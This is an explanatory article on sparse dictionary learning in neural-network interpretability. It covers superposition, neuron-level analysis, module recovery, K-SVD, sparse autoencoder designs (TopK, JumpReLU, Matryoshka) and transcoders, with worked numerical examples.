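# Sparse dictionary learning for recovering features and modules in trained neural networks

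## What are features and modules, and why are they hidden in a trained network?

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that take many vectors and find a set of directions, called the dictionary, so that each vector is close to a weighted sum of just a few of them. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed the idea for images and other signals. In the 2020s, researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, began to apply it to the internal numbers of trained language and vision models. They hope the directions match things a person can recognise, such as a topic or a visual shape. Related work looks for modules, which are larger parts of a network that each do one job. Both kinds of work must manage without labels, because training sets a network's numbers but doesn't label any of them.

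### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A neural network computes in layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes one layer as σ(Wx + b). The layer multiplies a list of input numbers x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry separately. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each coordinate of the result is a neuron, and the whole list for one input is the activation vector. A language model produces an activation vector, typically thousands of numbers long, at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and nobody decides during this process what each coordinate should represent.

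Some activation vectors have no coordinates worth inspecting. The residual stream of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, is a running vector that the layers read from and add to. An engineer could rotate it, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model with different coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a non-privileged basis. A basis is privileged where a function like the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, and it makes sense to ask what a neuron means only in a privileged basis.

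### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". This definition is hard to make precise. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary ones such as "cat plus car". Restricting the term to properties people understand would exclude any unfamiliar chemistry that a protein-folding network might use. They leaned towards defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that this is slightly circular. Many papers also use "feature" for whatever a dictionary-learning method outputs, which makes it unclear whether that output matches anything the network represents.

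The linear representation hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and that the vector for a given input is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives an example: the vector for "Paris" could be a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with no contribution from "baseball". The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text; only the step from feature strengths to activation vector has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect features to be directions. The next layer starts with a matrix multiplication, so a neuron there can pick up a feature in a single step only if the feature is stored as a direction.

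There is real but uneven evidence that networks represent features linearly. In a famous example, the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. The survey also describes an experiment on a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers reading its activations could tell white stones from black ones only 62–75% of the time, but could tell the current player's stones from the opponent's 99% of the time. The model did represent the board linearly, but relative to the current player, a description the experimenters had not tried first.

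Other features have not yet been redescribed in this way. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network stores token position in concentric shells. These cases are evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. They are compatible with the weak version, that some features are directions, but Lee and colleagues object that any counterexample would be, since a defender can always say that the feature in question was not one of the "some". They propose stating the claim for one feature in one layer of one model on one dataset. They also separate two claims that the literature often conflates: that a linear classifier can read a feature from the activations, and that the network uses the feature. Dictionary learning uses the hypothesis as a working assumption, though it is unknown how much of what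 a network represents fits it.

### Three features in two neurons

If features are directions, they are easiest to find when each one lines up with a single neuron. Some neurons in vision networks do represent one feature each, and curve detectors are the standard example. Elhage and colleagues found that this is rare in large language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

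A small case shows what this does to the neurons. Take a layer with two neurons and three features: the text is in French (feature 1), mentions a dog (feature 2), contains a date (feature 3). Their directions are

a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (−0.5, 0.87), a3 = (−0.5, −0.87),

three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. The activation vector is x = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + z3·a3, where each z is zero or positive and measures how strongly that feature is present. (The nonlinearity here must let negative values through, so this cannot be a ReLU layer.) With every active feature at strength 1, the neurons read as follows.

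| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| dog | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| date | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| French and dog | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| dog and date | −1 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature. Neuron 1 reads −0.5 for either a dog or a date, and a reading of 0.5 could mean faintly French text or fully French text with a dog in it. Neuron 2 measures dog minus date, so it reads zero when both are present, when only French is present, and when none of the three is.

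Reading the two neurons together works much better, provided one reads along the arrows instead of the axes. For a text that only mentions a dog, the inner product of x with a2 is 1, and with a1 and a3 it is −0.5 each. Discarding the negative values leaves feature 2 at the right strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this arrangement and shows that recovery is exact at any strength as long as only one feature is active at a time. With French and dog together, the three inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the method identifies the right two features but halves their strengths. This cross-talk between overlapping directions is called interference. When all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty text.

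The arrangement therefore helps when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed that such arrangements can emerge from training without being built in. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Real layers have far more room, since the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. However, the number of features a layer can usefully hold depends on how the values have to be read back.

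It is still a conjecture that large language models use superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that polysemantic neurons do not establish it. The simplest counterexample, which Shi and colleagues spell out, has two features and two neurons. If the features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, yet the features do not overlap and a rotation separates them without loss. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and they note that dictionary learning can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. A successful dictionary is therefore weak evidence for superposition. Dictionary learning can still be useful without superposition,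 because a feature at 45 degrees to the neuron axes is as hard to identify from a single neuron as a feature in superposition.

### The dictionary learning problem

In the example, the feature directions were given as arrows, but a trained network's weights don't come with a list of them. An analyst can run text through the network and record as many activation vectors as she likes. We can write each recorded vector as x = Dz, although in practice the equation holds only approximately. The columns of the matrix D are the atoms, ideally one per feature, and z is the sparse code, a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. In the example, D has two rows and three columns, and a text that mentions a dog has z = (0, 1, 0). Both D and z are unknown and have to be recovered from the recorded vectors alone. Levine contrasts this with compressed sensing, a well-understood branch of mathematics in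 which D is known and only z has to be found.

Without a sparsity requirement, the problem would be trivial and the answer useless, because the two neuron axes already reproduce every x perfectly. Sparsity favors the right dictionary, which needs only one nonzero coefficient to describe a dog, where the neuron axes need two. Sparsity is also needed to choose the code when D is known. The three arrows sum to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) produce the same activation vector, and only a preference for few nonzero entries selects the first.

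Suppose the recorded vectors are points in a plane and there are three features. If only one feature is active at a time, the points fall on three rays from the origin, and the directions of the atoms are visible in a plot. If pairs of features are often active together, many points lie in the sectors between the rays. Those sectors cover the whole plane, so the outline of the cloud no longer shows where the atoms are, and a method has to rely on where the points are dense.

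Even in the best case, the data can't fully determine a dictionary. Reordering the atoms, doubling an atom while halving its coefficient, or flipping the sign of both leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine everything about it except the order, scale and sign of its atoms. Levine notes that classical theorems guarantee this when the codes are exactly sparse and the combinations of active atoms are well spread. Network activations don't meet those conditions, because their features tend to occur together.

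Sparse dictionary learning is older than its use on neural networks. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether sparsity alone could explain how cells in the visual cortex respond. They cut 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes and searched for 192 patterns whose weighted sums would rebuild the patches. They minimised the squared error of the rebuilt patch plus a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. After about 400,000 patch presentations, most of the patterns were small and oriented, each tuned to its own scale, much like the preferred stimuli of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, does not produce such patterns.

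Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images built from components they had chosen, some of which overlapped, and it recovered those components. Nobody has a list of a trained network's true components, so recovered components can't be checked this way.

The equation is the same for networks as for images, with an activation vector in place of the image patch, but the algorithm had to change. Barez and colleagues explain that conventional methods run a separate search for the code of every vector, which is too slow for a modern language model. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to output the code directly, replaced these methods.

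### Modules, and three things to recover

A dictionary describes what a layer represents, but not which part of the network computed it. A module is a part of a network that does one identifiable job and passes its result to other parts. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compare modularity to beauty in art because everyone thinks it matters but nobody can say exactly what it is. One difficulty is that a module can be defined by its wiring or by its function. Structurally, a module is a group of neurons with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. Functionally, a module should handle one sub-task, respond to one kind of input, and have limited access to what happens elsewhere in the network, and the other modules should keep working if it is damaged.

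The wiring of a neural network is a poor guide to the function of its parts. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a network from two densely wired groups of 25 neurons, gave each group its own handwritten digit as input, and varied the number of connections between them. The task required each group to recognise its own digit and share roughly one bit about it. Networks that scored above 0.4 on the standard measure of structural modularity, which has a maximum of 0.5 for two equal groups, still showed only weak specialisation. Each group carried information about the other's digit unless very few connections joined the two groups.

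A network can also have separate functions that are not visible as groups of neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) use a test from neurology called double dissociation, in which removing one part must harm task A and spare task B, and removing another must do the reverse. They applied it to two tasks with no computation in common, in a recurrent network trained on eleven cognitive tasks. Removing the neurons that seemed to belong to each task produced a dissociation score of 0.00. Rotating the activation space and then removing a block of the new coordinates raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear change of coordinates raised it to 0.47. This is the 45-degree problem applied to whole computations instead of single features. Saha and colleagues stress that it is distinct from superposition. Two computations can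 each spread over every neuron and still occupy subspaces that an experimenter can switch off one at a time.

Other researchers look for modules in the weights. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) defines a module as the subset of weights that a network needs for one function, and finds this subset by learning a mask of zeros and ones over the trained weights. It then checks whether the network uses different modules for very different functions and the same module when a function recurs.

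"Recovering" the structure of a network can therefore mean three things, as a French text that mentions a dog illustrates. Dictionary learning on activations looks for directions, and would find some of a1 and some of a2 in this text's activation vector. This doesn't show how the network produced the dog signal, and Shi and colleagues caution that finding a direction does not by itself establish how the network uses it. Methods that divide up the weights, the network's trained numbers, are meant to identify which of them turn words into a dog signal, whatever the text. Sketching methods are meant to record a single run. They use random matrices to compress what the modules did into one short vector, from which a reader can later decode, at least in part, that the dog module acted on this text and what it passed on.

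## What can be learned by examining neurons one at a time?

A researcher can examine a network's neurons without first training a dictionary, and neurons were the first parts of deep networks that anyone tried to interpret. According to Barez and colleagues, a neuron that stands for "blue" should take a large value on the word "blue", stay near zero otherwise, and shift the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone changes its value. Most methods test only some of these criteria, so a neuron can pass one test and fail another.

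### Why a single neuron might mean something

A transformer's neurons are in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Each block multiplies the residual stream by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinearity to get the neurons' values. It then multiplies those values by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream.

The nonlinearity makes this basis privileged, because rotating the coordinates would change what the block computes. For example, if two neurons receive the values (1, −1), a ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and undoing the rotation gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Adjusting the neighbouring weights therefore can't compensate for the rotation, although it could in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues add that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but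 doesn't guarantee it.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much the choice of coordinates matters. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B phrases such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are" rather than "is". They then looked for the smallest set of coordinates that preserves this preference when every other coordinate is held at its average value. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the block's output, after the second matrix. With a better method of ranking neurons, about 200 were enough. Arora and colleagues suspect that the privileged basis explains why the sets of neurons were smaller.

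Residual stream coordinates are not completely arbitrary either. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, fed the same 627 sentences to pairs of language models. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most correlated coordinate of the other, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. Randomly rotating the coordinates lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in all twelve pairs, whereas it would have made no difference if the coordinates were arbitrary. The effect is reliable but small, since the best rotation they could find gave a much higher correlation than the original coordinates. It grew during training, and one possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately.

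### What makes a neuron fire

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a large body of text through the model, record the neuron's value at every token, and read the passages where it was highest. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model, with 70 million parameters, for which this method is misleading. In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 passages would conclude that the neuron detects a German word fragment, but it also activates on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, including "prime factors".

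A neuron can respond to different concepts at different strengths. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a neuron's activations for one concept tend to form a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts often have different centres. When the centres differ, the examples that activate the neuron most strongly show only the concept at the top of the range. In some neurons the curves overlap completely, so the strength of an activation does not indicate which concept caused it.

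How much a description of only the strong activations misses depends on how much the model uses the weaker ones. In the Goodfire study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on each pass, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. A description of the strong activations therefore covers most of what affects the model's predictions, although an average over all text could hide greater damage to a rare ability.

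Counts of interpretable neurons depend on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as one job. Newer MLP designs allow large negative values as well as positive ones, so researchers may count a neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says that it changes with both choices. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether to count this as one job or three is partly a matter of taste.

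### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

An analyst can reduce the guesswork by deciding on the concepts beforehand. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for image networks, using a collection of pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. A unit in these networks computes the same function at every position in the image, so its activations form a map. For each unit, Bau and colleagues

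1. found the threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions,
2. marked the regions of every image above that threshold,
3. compared those regions with the labelled regions for each of 1,197 concepts, and
4. divided the area of overlap by the total area that either region covers, a score called intersection over union (IoU).

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share 8% of their area. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks rank. They also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that activated each unit most. Among the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written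 by humans. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the collection had few labels for simple patterns and the method can't find concepts that nobody has labelled.

The same study provided early evidence that individual units matter. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer and again counted the distinct concepts that had a detector. The count fell by 80%, even though the rest of the network could undo the rotation and classify images exactly as well as before. If random directions were as interpretable as individual units, the count would have stayed about the same.

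### Starting from a feature: sparse probing

Sparse probing starts with a feature and searches for neurons that track it. An analyst labels tokens or passages by whether the feature is present, then trains a linear classifier (a probe) that may use the values of at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 does well on new text, a single neuron tracks the feature. Choosing the neurons is hard because the number of possible subsets grows rapidly with k. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average value differed most between the two classes. For small k, they then found the provably best subset of those neurons. For larger k, they retrained the probe repeatedly, dropping the neurons with the smallest weights each time.

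Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one context, such as French text. One fired on the keyword "return" only in code written in Go. In early layers, many neurons responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of three such neurons separated the phrase from almost everything else, which the researchers regard as superposition in a real language model.

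A probe's score can be misleading if its negative examples include too few of the other inputs that activate the neuron. One neuron identified the titles of research papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses, but by raw count, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section titles, which are too rare to appear often in a random sample of ordinary text. Results for probes that use several neurons (larger k) are ambiguous for another reason. If three neurons together detect living female soccer players, the feature could be in superposition, or the neurons could separately represent "living", "female" and "plays soccer".

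### Switching neurons off and forcing them on

Top examples, concept labels and probes all show correlations between a neuron and the input. To find out whether the model uses the neuron, an experimenter has to change its value, usually by setting it to zero, which is called ablation. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated a French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French text rose by 8% and the loss on other text barely changed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by 0.2%. That model has over 40 times as many neurons, so other neurons may serve much of the same function.

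*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) objects to setting neurons to zero because a neuron may never be at zero in normal use, so performance can drop for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. Its experiments instead replaced each neuron's value with that neuron's value on a different input.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that zeroing neurons and swapping in their values from other inputs can give very different results. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and picked 12 neurons whose ablation hurt the right answer most. Zeroing them cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. By the usual standard, the chosen neurons were involved in recalling capitals. But swapping in their values from other capital questions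 also did almost nothing. Those values were nearly the same on every question, typically about 2.5 in size and varying by about 0.1. The model relied on a constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital, such as Paris.

Neurons can also have a fitting description but no visible effect. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They sorted 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions into six groups and steered each group by multiplying its activations by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering just one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. The "state" group had equally plausible descriptions, including "statehood",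 but steering it did not change the model's top answer. The group may still contribute, since other neurons could compensate or the effect could be too small to change the top answer.

A successful intervention also doesn't show that only the chosen neurons could produce the effect. Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz produced the same kind of shift in three smaller models with questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering this requires identifying first Simba and then Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is into the run on the full question. In 26 of 32 such cases, the model then began its answer with the intermediate step, such as "Simba". Copying values into random neurons never had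 this effect.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. One to eight neurons were enough to make the model prefer the intermediate answer, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it alone. Values copied from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was just disruption.

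### Descriptions written by language models

A large model has too many neurons for people to describe by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model write a description of each neuron, and had a language model predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. They scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Cammarata, who started that project, recalls that about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by its most generous measure. This figure is hard to compare with the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all differ.

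Scoring a description of a neuron is harder than it looks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Share of activating images that fit it | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
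| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher who looks only at the images that activate the neuron can't tell whether to label it "pet" or "animal" if both labels fit every image. The human ratings in *Network Dissection* have this weakness, though its IoU score does not. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including IoU, F1 and plain correlation. Correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top-activating and random examples, as Bills and colleagues had done.

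Newer methods try to improve the descriptions as well as the scoring. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts a neuron's activating texts into clusters and describes each cluster separately, so that a neuron with two meanings gets two descriptions. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that write descriptions by running experiments on each neuron. A second model using these descriptions could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since a description that is much too broad could still rule out most random text. They also replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. Most impressively, the descriptions let a model write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only summarised the top examples would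 be unlikely to make this possible.

All of these descriptions cover when a neuron fires, but a neuron also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and one can check which words that vector makes more likely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist, which its automated description doesn't mention. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

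Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen this way detect harmful text better than keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also work about as well as trained methods for steering a model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many units in one type of learned dictionary are close copies of single neurons.

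Even if every neuron had a good description, there would be many descriptions to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's test of zeroing weak activations on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it had to keep about twenty times as many per token.

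## How is a sparse dictionary learned from a network's activations?

The dictionary D and the sparse codes z are each much easier to find if the other is known. If D is fixed, each code can be found separately by searching for a few atoms that add up to x. Finding the best D for fixed codes is a least-squares problem. Classical algorithms start from a guess at D and alternate between finding the codes and updating D.

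### K-SVD, the classical procedure

K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, is the usual example. Its objective is to minimise the total squared error, the sum of ‖x − Dz‖² over all recorded vectors. Every atom must have length one, and every code may have at most k nonzero coefficients. Each round of the algorithm has two steps.

1. Find the codes. Finding the best code is NP-hard, so in practice the algorithm settles for a good one. A simple method is matching pursuit, which picks the atom with the largest inner product with x, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats with the remainder until it has made k picks.
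2. Update the atoms, one at a time. For each atom, the algorithm takes the vectors whose codes use it and subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms. It then finds the single direction that best fits what is left, using a singular value decomposition (the "SVD" in the name). This direction replaces the atom, and the coefficients change to match.

If each code could use only one atom, with coefficient 1, K-SVD would be K-means clustering, with the atoms as cluster centres. Like K-means, it can converge to a solution that isn't the best one.

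The procedure is slow on large datasets. Every vector needs its own search, and the atoms must be updated one at a time because each update depends on the previous ones. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) report in *DB-KSVD* that earlier implementations had handled hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples. The activation vectors of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, have 2,304 dimensions, and Valentin and colleagues estimate that ordinary K-SVD would need over 30 days to learn 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million of these vectors. Researchers often want to use far more text, up to billions of tokens. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give this as the reason that researchers came to favor sparse autoencoders over classical methods.

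### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search for each code with a formula, and learns the formula and the dictionary together.

A researcher first collects activations by choosing a place in the model, often the residual stream at a middle or late layer, running text through the model and recording the vector at every token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a layer three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and one five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They centred each vector and scaled it to length one. Vectors from the same passage tend to be similar, so it helps to shuffle vectors from many texts before training.

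The encoder then computes the code:

z = s(W(x − b))

W has one row per latent. The inner product of that row with x − b is the latent's raw score, and the function s sets most of the scores to zero. Some versions add another constant to the scores before applying s. The decoder rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = Dz + b

The constant b lets the atoms describe how x differs from a typical activation vector, so that they don't have to rebuild the typical part every time. In the original design, the loss for one vector is

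‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … ).

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second, called an L1 penalty, favours codes whose coefficients are mostly zero and otherwise small. Gradient descent adjusts W, D and b together, one batch of vectors at a time. Encoding a vector takes one matrix multiplication, so training can continue as long as there is text. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

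This loss does not measure meaning or how the network later uses x. Researchers hope that if a dictionary describes activations accurately with few atoms, its atoms will also match the network's features.

### What the different designs fix

The original design uses a ReLU for s, with the L1 penalty. It must also fix the length of every atom at one. Otherwise training could drive the penalty toward zero by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients to match, without making the codes any sparser.

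A harder problem is shrinkage, in which the penalty meant to limit the number of active latents also makes the active ones too weak. Suppose x is exactly one atom at strength 1. The loss for a coefficient z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best coefficient is 0.9 instead of the true 1. Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage in trained SAEs by freezing the choice of active latents and re-solving for their values. In ReLU models, the values went up on average.

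Several designs avoid shrinkage by selecting the active latents and setting their strengths separately. In gated SAEs, described in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one part of the encoder selects which latents are active, another computes their strengths, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first part.

TopK SAEs drop the L1 penalty. They keep the k largest scores, set the rest to zero, and train on reconstruction error alone. This removes the cause of shrinkage, and when Gao and colleagues re-solved for the activation values in TopK models, the values did not rise on average. Researchers can also set the sparsity level directly by choosing k, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to try different values of λ until they reach the sparsity they want.

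Another problem is that many latents stop firing during training. A latent that never fires contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so gradient descent has no signal with which to improve it. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. They made two changes:

- They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder, with each row of W equal to the matching atom.
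- They added a small extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever error the live ones leave behind.

With both changes, only 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. An older remedy periodically resets dead latents to new random directions.

TopK's drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however much there is to describe. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead apply the limit to a whole batch, keeping the n × k largest scores across all n vectors. In one of their SAEs, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The tokens with very few were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest scores kept during training, so that a latent's value doesn't depend on the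 other texts in the batch. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. A score below the threshold becomes zero, and a score above it passes through unchanged. For example, interference from other features might give a latent scores of up to 0.3 when its own feature is absent. A ReLU encoder can remove these only by subtracting 0.3 from every score, which turns a true 0.8 into 0.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 removes them and keeps the 0.8. The penalty depends on the number of active latents, not their size, so it doesn't cause shrinkage. However, a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one. Reaching a chosen sparsity level also takes trial and error. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU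 in both models they tested. On Gemma 2 2B, though, JumpReLU reconstructions degraded the model's predictions less, except at the sparsest setting.

Matryoshka training changes the loss and can be combined with any of these choices of s. It arranges the latents in nested groups of increasing size and trains each group, from the smallest to the whole dictionary, to reconstruct x as well as it can by itself. This addresses absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, an SAE with a "mammal" latent and a "pig" latent would need both for a text about pigs, since every pig is a mammal. It can use only one by building "mammal" into the "pig" atom and letting the "mammal" latent fire for every mammal except pigs. The code is sparser, but the "mammal" label no longer accurately describes when that latent fires. A small group of latents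 has no room for a separate pig latent, so its "mammal" latent has to cover pigs too.

In all these designs, coefficients can't be negative, or almost never are. Nelson and colleagues note that trained dictionaries therefore often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, which use two latents for one line. They adopt a version of TopK that keeps the scores with the largest absolute value, positive or negative. This saves latents but can cause problems. The French, dog and date arrows sum to zero, so the sparsest description of a French text about a dog would then be the date arrow with a coefficient of −1.

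### Transcoders

Researchers use a transcoder to describe a layer's computation as well as its activations. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but its encoder reads the input x of a layer, usually an MLP block, and its decoder predicts the block's output y instead of reconstructing x. The reconstruction error becomes ‖y − Dz − b′‖², where b′ is a constant for the output. Each latent's row of W is the direction it responds to in the block's input, and its atom is the direction it adds to the block's output. The transcoder can replace the block, with a few active latents approximating the computation of thousands of neurons. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats transcoders, which it credits to Dunefsky and colleagues, as a variant of the same dictionary-learning problem.

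A low error shows that the transcoder's outputs match the block's on the kind of text used for testing, but the block might compute them differently.

### Three features through an encoder

The three-feature example shows what this kind of encoder can and can't do. The directions are a1 = (1, 0) for French, a2 = (−0.5, 0.87) for dog and a3 = (−0.5, −0.87) for date. Suppose training has found the right dictionary, b is zero, s is a ReLU, and the encoder is tied, meaning the rows of W are the atoms.

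| Input | Scores Wx | Code after ReLU | True code |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (French) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| a1 + a2 (French and dog) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

When French and dog are both present, interference again halves their strengths, so the decoder returns only half of x. The example has no penalty, so this isn't penalty shrinkage.

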